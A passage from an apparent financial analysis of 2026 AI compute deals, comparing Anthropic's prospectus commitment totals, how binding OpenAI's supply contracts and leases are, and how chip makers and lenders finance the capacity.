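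The cost of the further TPU purchase is much less certain. Anthropic expects to pay Google and other providers $125 billion to $150 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Zinner writes that the final sum depends on, among other things, how much capacity arrives, how Anthropic deploys it, what it costs and whether certain conditions are met. Anthropic has committed to the purchase but leaves it out of its total because the amount isn't fixed.

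An earlier report put Anthropic's commitment to Google Cloud at $200 billion over five years. That is far above the minimum in the filing, but Zinner could not determine whether the two figures cover the same agreements.

### Why the published totals differ

At least six totals for Anthropic's commitments appeared between late September and mid-November 2026.

| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
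| $518 billion | September 29 | Six suppliers in a confidential draft |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | October 26 filing | $417 billion of agreements plus the further TPU purchase |
| $637 billion | October 26 filing | Seven contracts with stated sums |
| About $800 billion | October 26 filing | Apparently the seven contracts, the further TPU purchase and AMD |
| $895.4 billion | November 2 amendment | Anthropic's own total of purchases and leases |
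| $900.9 billion | November 10 amendment | The same, updated |

The $518 billion in the Reuters report consists of $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for xAI and about $20 billion for AMD. The draft described about 80 percent of the total as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The first four suppliers account for that share, which suggests that Anthropic counted xAI and AMD as the flexible part.

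The $637 billion total comes from Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Most of the increase over the draft came from new or larger contracts. Google's minimum rose by $3.4 billion, Microsoft's minimum by $13.5 billion and SpaceXAI's maximum by $36 billion. Nscale and Lambda added $85.9 billion, while AMD's $20 billion was no longer included. The total combines $269.4 billion of minimums, $161.2 billion of leases and $206.4 billion of maximums, so Anthropic could pay more or less than this under the seven contracts.

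International Business Times UK reports that MarketWatch reached a figure of "up to $807 billion". MarketWatch probably added $150 billion for the further TPU purchase and $20 billion for AMD to the $637 billion, since the sum matches. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) also gives roughly $800 billion, based on its own calculation.

The $567 billion figure is lower because it starts from a narrower set of commitments. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), citing Fortune, adds the further TPU purchase to $417 billion of agreements lasting from one to 20 years. It dates those agreements to the end of 2025, which is almost certainly wrong because Anthropic signed its current contracts with Google and Amazon in March and April 2026.

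Anthropic's own total of $900.9 billion leaves out the further TPU purchase but is still larger, because it includes many smaller suppliers and long leases. The seven contracts come to $643.8 billion with Google's higher minimum. If Anthropic counts each of them in full, about $257 billion of its total belongs to other arrangements, which should include Fluidstack and data center and power agreements. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found a commitment of about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud company that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name.

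The split between purchases and leases is harder to establish. According to The National Law Review, the formal table of obligations in the November 2 amendment totaled about $320 billion, nearly all of it purchase commitments. That leaves about $575 billion outside the table. Much of it is probably leases that hadn't started, since Anthropic already had $321.4 billion of those at the end of June.

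The $900.9 billion total leaves out arrangements without a fixed sum, estimated at $150 billion to $175 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). The further TPU purchase makes up all but $25 billion of this, and AMD may account for most of the rest. Adding these estimates brings the total to more than $1 trillion without including any new contracts.

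### When the payments fall due

According to the November 10 amendment, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 30, 2027 (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026) and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

| Period | Sum | Average per year |
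|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Spending in the first year will already be much higher than it was in 2026. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter, or about $39 billion at an annual rate. SpaceXAI alone could account for about $31 billion of the $70.7 billion if all its capacity arrives in December and Anthropic keeps the contract.

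The payments will be hardest to cover from late 2027 to 2030, when they average $117 billion a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in only $68 billion of revenue a year. Its revenue that quarter was $1.72 for each dollar spent on compute, down from $2.08 in the second quarter. To keep the ratio at $1.72, it would need about $200 billion of revenue a year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) likewise concludes that Anthropic needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup the spending.

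Anthropic held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September. At $83 a share, the offering and a private placement would raise about $105 billion more before fees. Together, these sums would cover a little over half of what falls due by the end of 2030, if Anthropic spent them on nothing else. In December 2025, before Anthropic signed most of these contracts, Amodei said that it plans for a scenario near the 10th percentile of expected growth so that it can still pay its suppliers if demand is lower than expected.

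The low average after 2030 probably doesn't mean Anthropic expects to spend less then. Many of its chip and cloud contracts end by 2034, and it will have to replace them if it is still growing. The payments furthest out are probably for buildings and power.

### Fixed debts or options

Some accounts treat the full $895.4 billion of Anthropic's deals almost as debt. *Future in motion*, by Muppidi and Huang, says Anthropic "largely cannot back out of" them. The opposite view is that most of the sum is optional, because suppliers still have to build the capacity and Anthropic can leave if they don't. We can test both views by sorting the contracts.

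| What Anthropic owes | Contracts | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Payment regardless of use | Google, Amazon, Broadcom | $392.5 billion |
| Payment that depends on delivery, with a right to cancel late or missing tranches | Microsoft, Nscale | $89.5 billion |
| Payment until it ends the contract on notice | SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Payment that depends on delivery, with no fixed sum | Further TPU purchase | $125 billion to $150 billion, outside the total |
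| Exit terms unclear | Lambda, Fluidstack, AMD | More than $100 billion |

The Google, Amazon and Broadcom contracts, which make up about 44 percent of the $900.9 billion, are the most like fixed debts. The comparison is still loose, because a borrower already has the lender's money, whereas these suppliers have to provide chips or services for years before they earn the full amount. The customer must pay "regardless of use" but not regardless of delivery, since a supplier that failed to provide the capacity could be in breach. As Zinner points out, a right to payment is worth only as much as the customer's ability to pay. If Anthropic ran out of money, its suppliers might have to accept less.

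The view that the sums are mostly options has less support. The SpaceXAI contract is the only one Anthropic is known to be able to end simply because it no longer wants the capacity, and the contract's full $120.5 billion is about 13 percent of the total. Anthropic's rights against Microsoft and Nscale apply only if those companies are late, not if Anthropic's own sales disappoint.

Infobae reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24 percent, depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing, facilities and regulatory approval. The National Law Review gives $313.8 billion for purchase commitments, so one of the two figures may have a wrong digit. The smaller figure is plausible because the amounts for SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda total $206.4 billion. If the smaller figure is correct, about three quarters of the $895.4 billion is firm, close to the 80 percent in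 the September draft.

A more practical test is whether Anthropic could pay if its revenue stopped growing. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest deals, with SpaceXAI, Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. Adding up the yearly averages for each supplier gives the same total. If Anthropic ended the SpaceXAI agreements, it would save about $37 billion a year but still owe the other four about $66 billion a year, almost all of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. It would have little left for staff, other suppliers and other expenses, and would have to draw on its cash.

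Anthropic gains the right to leave its contract with SpaceXAI in early 2027, but it loses a chance to cancel each time Microsoft or Nscale delivers a tranche on time. By the late 2020s, when its yearly payments are highest, Anthropic may have fewer ways to reduce them than in 2027.

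## How much of the announced capacity is binding

OpenAI's announcements have been the largest in the industry, but without a public prospectus, outsiders can't tell how much of the spending is binding. Announcements and press reports use "deal" for anything from a stated hope to a 20-year lease. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI computing contracts, and public documents give no cancellation terms for $688 billion of that.

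### From ambition to delivery

A compute deal usually becomes binding in stages, though it can skip some of them.

| Stage | What the parties owe | Example from OpenAI's deals |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition | Nothing, because no other company has agreed to anything | Altman's plan for 30 gigawatts |
| Letter of intent | Usually nothing if talks fail, apart from side terms such as confidentiality | Nvidia's 10 gigawatts |
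| Framework agreement | Later orders must follow the agreed terms, but there may be no minimum volume | Probably AMD's 6 gigawatts |
| Option | One party may extend the deal, and the other must accept if it does | Nvidia's right to back another 3.75 gigawatts in Ohio |
| Signed order or lease | The supplier must deliver and the customer must pay, often on conditions | Oracle's 4.5 gigawatts |
| Delivery | The customer pays for capacity it can use | The first AMD racks running OpenAI's work |

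In early November 2025, RTÉ's *OpenAI, Amazon strike $38 billion deal for ChatGPT maker to use AWS* reported Altman's statement that OpenAI was committed to spending $1.4 trillion on 30 gigawatts. That is about $47 billion per gigawatt, roughly the cost of building a site and filling it with chips. The $1.4 trillion therefore looks like the estimated cost of reaching a target rather than a sum OpenAI was obliged to pay. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon totaled $588 billion at the time.

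Preliminary agreements can lapse quickly. In August 2026 TensorWave, a neocloud that runs only AMD chips, agreed to lease up to 650 megawatts at Project Matador, a planned campus near Amarillo, Texas. The two sides missed the deadline for completing the deal, leaving the developer, Fermi, without a tenant, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*. Fermi then reached an agreement with an unnamed hyperscaler for 600 megawatts. That customer hasn't signed a lease either, but it has promised $200 million in advance, partly to bring power to the site, so withdrawing would presumably cost it money.

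Which company signs also matters. *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports, citing Nvidia's regulatory filing, that the tenant in Ohio will be an OpenAI affiliate. A landlord can't automatically collect an affiliate's unpaid rent from the parent company, which is one reason to ask for a guarantee.

### OpenAI's deals since autumn 2025

The table gives the latest known status of each deal in early December 2026.

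| Supplier or site | Headline size | Legal form | First delivery | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 4.5 gigawatts, about $300 billion | Signed contract, exit terms undisclosed | Contract runs from 2027 | Same size; Oracle says it has the funding to build |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Signed commitment, exit terms undisclosed | No separate date; OpenAI already used Azure | Same size |
| Amazon | $38 billion | Signed contract, exit terms undisclosed | November 2025 | Enlarged to $138 billion |
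| Nvidia | 10 gigawatts, up to $100 billion of investment | Letter of intent | Planned for late 2026 | Investment replaced by a $30 billion stake; chip plans enlarged to about 12 gigawatts |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts | Reportedly binding, probably a framework | First gigawatt planned for late 2026 | First racks running |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts | Supply partnership, firm orders unclear | Planned for late 2026 | Outside AIStockWire's count of signed contracts |
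| Georgia site | 3.2 gigawatts | Signed power contract | From 2028 | Site plan approved; three lawsuits |
| Ohio site (new in 2026) | Up to 8 gigawatts | 20-year lease | From 2028 | Signed in August 2026 |

OpenAI's three large cloud contracts, with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, have held up best. Oracle's should run for about five years, according to *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026). ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026) reports that Oracle said in November it had secured the money for its current round of investment. Microsoft's $250 billion contract was part of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Amazon's original contract covered seven years, with all the capacity due by the end of 2026 and room to expand afterwards. Amazon and OpenAI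 have since added $100 billion to it.

The German article also lists up to $22.4 billion for CoreWeave and about $20 billion for Cerebras, a chip designer. The rest of AIStockWire's $730.4 billion is the $688 billion for Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, which has no disclosed cancellation terms. AIStockWire warns that missing terms don't mean OpenAI can cancel. Even so, OpenAI may not have to pay the full amounts, since many of them are upper limits.

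The $730.4 billion includes nothing for the chip deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which The Information put at 26 gigawatts in October 2025. The AMD deal is the firmest of the three. AllMind AI describes it as a binding pact, but Quartz's *Tracking OpenAI's flurry of deals with Nvidia, Walmart, AMD, and more* gives a delivery date only for the first gigawatt. OpenAI earns the right to buy AMD shares as it reaches milestones for capacity and purchases. If it bought less than 6 gigawatts, it would probably forgo some of those shares, but it isn't clear whether it would owe AMD anything.

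OpenAI also withdrew from sites in the United Kingdom, Norway and Texas in the months before July 2026, according to insider.gr's *OpenAI*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

### What became of Nvidia's letter of intent

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as each gigawatt went into service, and the companies expected to finalise the details "in the coming weeks" (NVIDIA, 2025).

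After announcing a planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI, Nvidia warned in its next quarterly filing that there was "no assurance" of a definitive agreement (Wccftech). In December 2025, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the companies still hadn't completed one (Fortune, 2025). By February 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was telling reporters that the $100 billion was "never a commitment" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says*, 2026). Nvidia took a $30 billion equity stake instead (Tech Times, *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B*, 2026).

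The plan to buy chips survived. In August 2026 Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* put OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 gigawatts through 2030. Nvidia didn't say how much of that was existing and how much was planned, and press accounts soon dropped the distinction. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*, for example, describes all 12 gigawatts as capacity OpenAI had committed to building.

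### Georgia and Ohio

Different parts of a single site can be at different stages. OpenAI has a 25-year agreement with the utility Georgia Power for up to 3.2 gigawatts at its planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia. The power should arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032, but the utility can temporarily withhold up to 1 gigawatt when demand on the grid is high, according to CBS News' *OpenAI is bringing a massive AI data center to Georgia*. The contract has cleared state review, as CBS News' *Effingham County residents sue over zoning change* notes, so the electricity is the most secure part of the project.

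OpenAI's hold on the land is less secure. One lawsuit asks a court to void the land transfer and OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the county's development authority, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI’s massive Georgia data center project faces legal challenges* (2026). Another challenges the zoning change that allowed data centers on the site. A third alleges fraud and conspiracy, and no court has ruled on those claims, according to IBTimes UK's *Residents Say OpenAI's $20B Data Centre Was Planned in Secret Meetings*. County commissioners still approved the preliminary site plan in November, completing the second of three reviews. OpenAI plans to start construction in early 2027, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast* (2026).

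The buildings and chips were even less certain when OpenAI announced the project. In July it was looking for partners to help finance the site, which it expected to cost more than $30 billion. That figure excludes GPUs and other hardware, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. At the Epoch AI and Foxconn prices given earlier, computers for 3.2 gigawatts of site power would cost another $65 billion to $105 billion. The 3.2 gigawatts is therefore contracted electricity, not contracted computing capacity.

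In Ohio, OpenAI has also signed a lease for the buildings. The landlord is SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*, a Wall Street Journal report, puts the campus at 10 gigawatts, with about 5 gigawatts of power in the first phase. CNA's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* puts it at 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, with 4.25 in the first phase. These figures may both be right, because the higher ones are about 1.2 times the lower ones, which is what a PUE (the ratio of total facility power to computing power) of 1.2 would produce.

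OpenAI will start paying for the Ohio site only when capacity is ready to lease, and the first 800 megawatts should be running by 2028, according to insider.gr's *Έως και 105 δισ. δολάρια για data center της OpenAI*. OpenAI also seems able to terminate the lease. Nvidia is guaranteeing part of it, and Avcioglu reports that the guarantee can end early if OpenAI terminates the lease "according to its terms", which aren't public.

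### Counting the same gigawatt twice

Chip makers and cloud companies both announce their deals in gigawatts, and OpenAI may need a deal of each kind for the same capacity. For example, the chips it orders from AMD have to go into somebody's data center.

TensorWave's contract with OpenAI is a clear example, because the companies have explained how it relates to the AMD deal. TensorWave will provide 457 megawatts of capacity on AMD's MI455X GPUs for six years, starting in the first half of 2027. As Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports, this capacity falls under OpenAI's existing partnership with AMD. Someone who adds up the two headlines gets:

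6 gigawatts + 0.457 gigawatts = 6.457 gigawatts

The total is still 6 gigawatts, because the TensorWave contract only determines where 0.457 of them will go. OpenAI and AMD haven't yet named any other providers, so the locations of the other 5.5 gigawatts aren't public.

Money can also be counted twice. TensorWave's price is undisclosed, but Nscale's contract with Anthropic is almost identical in size and length. At Nscale's rate, OpenAI would pay TensorWave about $45 billion. If AMD earns $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, in line with the chip suppliers' estimates given earlier, its sales for this capacity would be $7 billion to $9 billion. TensorWave would recover that cost through OpenAI's rent, so adding AMD's sales to the rent would count the chips twice. If TensorWave leases the buildings, the rent it pays could be counted twice too. AIStockWire keeps data center leases out of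 its main total to avoid this.

The Nvidia deals overlap much more. Nvidia's 12 gigawatts include the first 4.25 in Ohio, because Nvidia says that backing the other 3.75 there would bring the total to about 16. The other 7.75 of the 12 gigawatts must be elsewhere, and much of that is probably in data centers that Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon rent to OpenAI. Amazon's original contract, for example, is for Nvidia chips.

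The headline gigawatt figures in the table add up to 41.7, using the original 10 for Nvidia. The three chip deals account for 26 of that total. If the Oracle, Georgia and Ohio sites all use chips from those deals, their 15.7 gigawatts are already part of the 26.

The first widely reported total may have counted some capacity twice. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* described agreements with Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and CoreWeave for more than 20 gigawatts, at about $50 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's 10 gigawatts, AMD's 6 and Oracle's 4.5 add up to 20.5, so the total apparently counted Oracle's buildings separately from any Nvidia chips inside them. The $1 trillion figure was also an estimate of construction costs, not the value of signed contracts.

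Double counting can also mislead chip makers. In November 2026 Altman warned that several of them might be planning production around the same orders from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to Fakti.bg. If Nvidia and AMD both expect to supply all the chips for the same data center, at least one of them will sell fewer than it planned.

### How much OpenAI has signed for

A better estimate starts with the contracts for places where chips will run. Some of these give only a dollar value, which can be converted to gigawatt-years at the $13.3 billion per gigawatt-year that OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay Oracle. The German article gives terms of five to eight years for the contracts it lists.

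| Contract | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 4.5 gigawatts |
| Ohio lease | 4.25 to 8 gigawatts |
| TensorWave | 0.46 gigawatts |
| Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave and Cerebras ($430.4 billion) | about 4 to 6.5 gigawatts |
| Total | about 13 to 19 gigawatts |

On this estimate, OpenAI has signed for roughly half of Altman's 30 gigawatts. The estimate is rough because the dollar contracts may cover cheaper or more expensive capacity than Oracle's, and OpenAI may never spend up to the ceilings. The table leaves out Georgia, where OpenAI has a power contract but in July was still looking for partners to finance the buildings.

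It is not known how much of the 13 to 19 gigawatts OpenAI would have to pay for if it no longer wanted them. Anthropic's take-or-pay contracts with Google and Amazon suggest that the share could be large. But OpenAI was in a different bargaining position when it signed with Oracle and Microsoft in 2025, so it may have obtained other terms.

### Projected spending through 2030

Projections of OpenAI's spending can include contracts it hasn't signed, and they leave out payments due after 2030, so they don't measure its binding commitments. Press reports during 2026 put its projected compute spending through 2030 at about $600 billion, then $750 billion, and later $856 billion. If all three used the same definition, the projection rose by 43 percent.

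The $600 billion projection isn't comparable to Altman's $1.4 trillion, so the lower figure doesn't by itself show a cut. The $1.4 trillion apparently covers the full cost of building 30 gigawatts, much of which cloud companies and landlords would pay upfront. OpenAI would repay them through rent over many years; Oracle's contract, for example, runs past 2030.

The $750 billion projection is easy to confuse with the $730.4 billion of signed contracts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares $750 billion for OpenAI with $517 billion for Anthropic, but the first figure is projected spending and the second is a total of signed compute deals, so the comparison doesn't show which company has committed to more.

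Nvidia has published its own $600 billion figure, for "NVIDIA compute" through 2030. It covers only Nvidia's products, and probably includes systems that cloud companies buy and rent to OpenAI. It also seems to assume that the Ohio site expands. Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue from each generation of systems in the first 4.25 gigawatts, or $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. At those prices, 12 gigawatts would bring in $424 billion to $565 billion, which falls short of $600 billion, while 16 gigawatts would bring in $565 billion to $753 billion.

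### Whether OpenAI can pay

In October 2025 Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm DA Davidson, said that OpenAI was "in no position to make any of these commitments". At the time, The Decoder put OpenAI's annual revenue at about $12 billion and said the company could lose about $10 billion that year. Asked about profit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that becoming profitable was "not in my top-10 concerns".

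OpenAI's revenue has since grown about fourfold. It was an annualised $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. But that was about 20 percent below OpenAI's internal target, and growth had stalled since the end of the third quarter, partly because its GPT-6.2 model had a slow start. AI shares had already fallen in October on a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was much lower than investors had believed (Wheatley 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

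An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the November figures by saying that annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, that advertising was growing rapidly, and that the company was "still in the very early stages" of realising the technology's economic potential.

OpenAI's commitments have shrunk relative to its revenue. Its contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon were worth about 29 times the $20 billion of annualised revenue it expected at the end of 2025. With the enlarged Amazon contract, they are worth about 14 times the latest annualised revenue figure.

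The yearly bill is still a serious problem for OpenAI. Oracle's contract averages $60 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI's revenue. The other $430.4 billion would add at least $54 billion a year over terms of up to eight years. If OpenAI had to pay the full amounts, it would owe an average of about $114 billion a year, or 2.3 times its current revenue, excluding any rent in Ohio. Anthropic's five largest deals would average about 1.5 times its current revenue.

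Luria was therefore right that OpenAI couldn't pay for these contracts from the revenue it had, and it still can't. Whether it can pay later depends on how quickly revenue grows before the capacity arrives and how much of the bill it can postpone or avoid. New investment can cover only a small part of the gap. OpenAI is trying to raise $20 billion, after first seeking at least $30 billion. Raising $20 billion would cover Oracle's average bill for four months.

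Investors seem to expect the suppliers to share any loss. On December 4, after the revenue report, Oracle's shares fell 9.4 percent and CoreWeave's 12.2 percent. Cerebras, whose contract with OpenAI is worth almost 40 times its 2025 revenue, fell 17.7 percent.

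## Who finances the capacity before it earns revenue

OpenAI's weak sales hurt Oracle, CoreWeave and Cerebras because these suppliers have to pay for chips and buildings long before OpenAI's rent covers the cost. Almost every compute deal needs someone to pay upfront, and developers are risky borrowers for sums this large. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt yields about 8.5 percent, according to the newsletter thezvi. Most deals therefore rely on a financially stronger company that lends to the developer, guarantees its rent, buys its shares or builds the capacity with its own money.

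### One site, from the building to the chips

TeraWulf has leased out about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky for 20 years and will hand over the capacity during 2027 and 2028. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists the lease among Anthropic's deals. At the going rate for a powered shell, about $2 million per megawatt a year, the rent would be about $800 million a year, or $16 billion over the term. TeraWulf has to pay the builders before it collects that rent. Global Data Center Hub explains that owners can finance projects like this because the tenant has promised to pay.

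Separate lenders finance the chips. According to Apollo (2026), the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone put up $35 billion in June 2026 for Broadcom's chips and networking at sites based on Fluidstack's capacity, which will give Anthropic more than 1 gigawatt. At that price, equipping the Kentucky campus similarly would cost up to $14 billion.

In October, Broadcom and its partners announced a second deal, for $63 billion, in which a new company called a special purpose vehicle, rather than Anthropic, borrows the money, buys the equipment from Broadcom and leases it to Anthropic. Such a vehicle usually owns only the equipment and the lease, so its lenders depend on the rent and on the chips' resale value if the rent stops. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion to finance Broadcom AI*, a Reuters report, puts the senior loans at about $43.5 billion, or 69 percent of the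 total. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging them. The rest is junior debt, which the vehicle repays only after the senior loans. Blackstone is providing the committed part of the junior debt.

Broadcom guarantees part of the chips' value. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of the outstanding debt, Broadcom pays the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If the vehicle still owed $50 billion at default, the sale and the guarantee together would bring in at least $36.25 billion, enough to cover the $34.5 billion in senior loans if they still made up 69 percent of the debt.

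| Chips sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $10 billion |
| $20 billion | $16.3 billion | Nothing | $13.8 billion |
| Nothing | $36.3 billion | Nothing | $13.8 billion |

The senior lenders are therefore exposed more to Broadcom than to Anthropic. In a default, TeraWulf would lose its rent but keep a powered building that it could offer to another tenant.

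Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion under this guarantee and $29 billion under the June one. Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that several such deals in a short period would increase the risk. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want their program to support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, for developers including OpenAI. At the June price, that would take up to $700 billion of financing. If Broadcom covered the same share as in the first two deals, it would guarantee roughly $480 billion to $580 billion. It will probably have to guarantee a smaller share or find other companies to take on some of the risk.

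### Notes, staged investments, warrants and guarantees

Broadcom has also agreed to help with the rent. Under an agreement that took effect in March 2026, Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of chip rent with notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that Anthropic can't draw any of this money as cash. The interest is 9 percent a year, and each quarter Broadcom adds it to the debt:

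$1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)²⁰ = $1.56 billion after five years

If Anthropic used $2.1 billion of notes every quarter, it would owe about $52 billion after five years. The interest rate is close to the yield on its junior debt, so Broadcom isn't lending cheaply, but the notes let Anthropic keep its cash for other expenses. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and Broadcom may be able to convert notes into shares at 85 percent of the market price. Broadcom would then get about $1.18 billion of shares for each $1 billion of debt, at the expense of the other shareholders.

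Google and Amazon provide money in stages. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March 2026 agreement and promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. According to Zinner, the extra money depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months and on conditions in certain compute contracts. Anthropic says it has always exceeded the revenue targets, but Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses one, which is when Anthropic would need it most.

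Amazon's further $15 billion depends on capacity instead, and comes in blocks of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones under the two companies' commercial agreements. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans that it couldn't convert into shares because doing so would have raised its stake in Anthropic above 12 percent. When the loans fall due, Amazon can recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements.

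AMD pays OpenAI in shares for buying its chips. It has given OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the right to buy them in blocks as it takes delivery of up to 6 gigawatts of chips, provided AMD's share price also reaches certain levels. For every $100 in AMD's share price, the full warrant is worth $16 billion. At chip suppliers' estimates of $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, AMD's sales would be $90 billion to $120 billion, so the warrant is a large discount paid for by AMD's existing shareholders. If OpenAI stops buying, AMD loses the later sales but keeps the shares OpenAI hasn't yet earned.

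Nvidia could lose up to $105 billion on its guarantee of OpenAI's lease in Ohio. SB Energy, the landlord, can borrow more cheaply if its lenders know that Nvidia will cover unpaid rent. At the going rate for a powered shell, renting 4.25 gigawatts would cost about $170 billion over 20 years, so the guarantee would cover roughly 60 percent of the rent. Nvidia takes this risk because it expects large sales to the site with each generation of its systems.

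Chip makers now compete on financing as well as on chips. Gil Luria of DA Davidson thinks Broadcom needs to offer financing support because Nvidia does. After the June deal, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, summoned Wall Street executives to California and demanded a bigger deal. They pledged to mobilize $500 billion but hadn't yet provided any of it, according to Mint's *Wall Street pledged to mobilize $500 billion for Nvidia*.

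### The hyperscalers' own spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay for most of their data centers with money from their existing businesses. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) shows that their planned 2026 capital spending, which covers data centers and other long-lived assets, has risen during the year.

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
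| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | More than $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | More than $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

These totals overlap with the developers' contracts. Amazon's capital spending, for example, includes data centers that it rents to Anthropic. Much of the spending also serves other cloud customers or the companies' own products.

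In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies' capital spending was $496.7 billion, almost as much as the $498 billion in cash their operations brought in, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. In the same period a year earlier, operating cash exceeded capital spending by $144.3 billion. Google and Meta spent more than $66 billion on share buybacks in that earlier period and nothing in 2026.

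In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than their operations brought in, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. Amazon's shortfall was $33.5 billion, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. The four companies and Oracle together issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months. Bank of America estimates that hyperscalers' capital spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027 and exceed their cash flow by about $163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

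The companies justify the spending with their cloud sales. Google Cloud's revenue grew 103 percent in the third quarter, Microsoft's Azure 48 percent and Amazon's cloud business 39 percent, and Amazon's backlog more than doubled to $578 billion, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). Google's parent, Alphabet, still lost 12.3 percent of its market value in one day after reporting those results. Up to two fifths of Amazon's backlog could come from Anthropic and OpenAI alone, and that share depends on their ability to pay.

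SpaceX is in a riskier position than the four hyperscalers. It plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centers, according to Finance.ua, but Anthropic will soon be able to leave its SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice.

### When a supplier's money comes back as revenue

In circular funding, a supplier invests in a customer that uses the money to buy from the supplier. For example, a cloud company could pay $10 billion for a developer's shares, and the developer could spend all of that money on the company's cloud service, which costs $7 billion to provide.

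| | Cloud company's cash | Cloud company's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Buys shares | −$10 billion | Shares worth $10 billion |
| Sells computing | +$10 billion | Revenue of $10 billion |
| Pays to provide it | −$7 billion | Costs of $7 billion |
| Result | −$7 billion | Profit of $3 billion, plus the shares |

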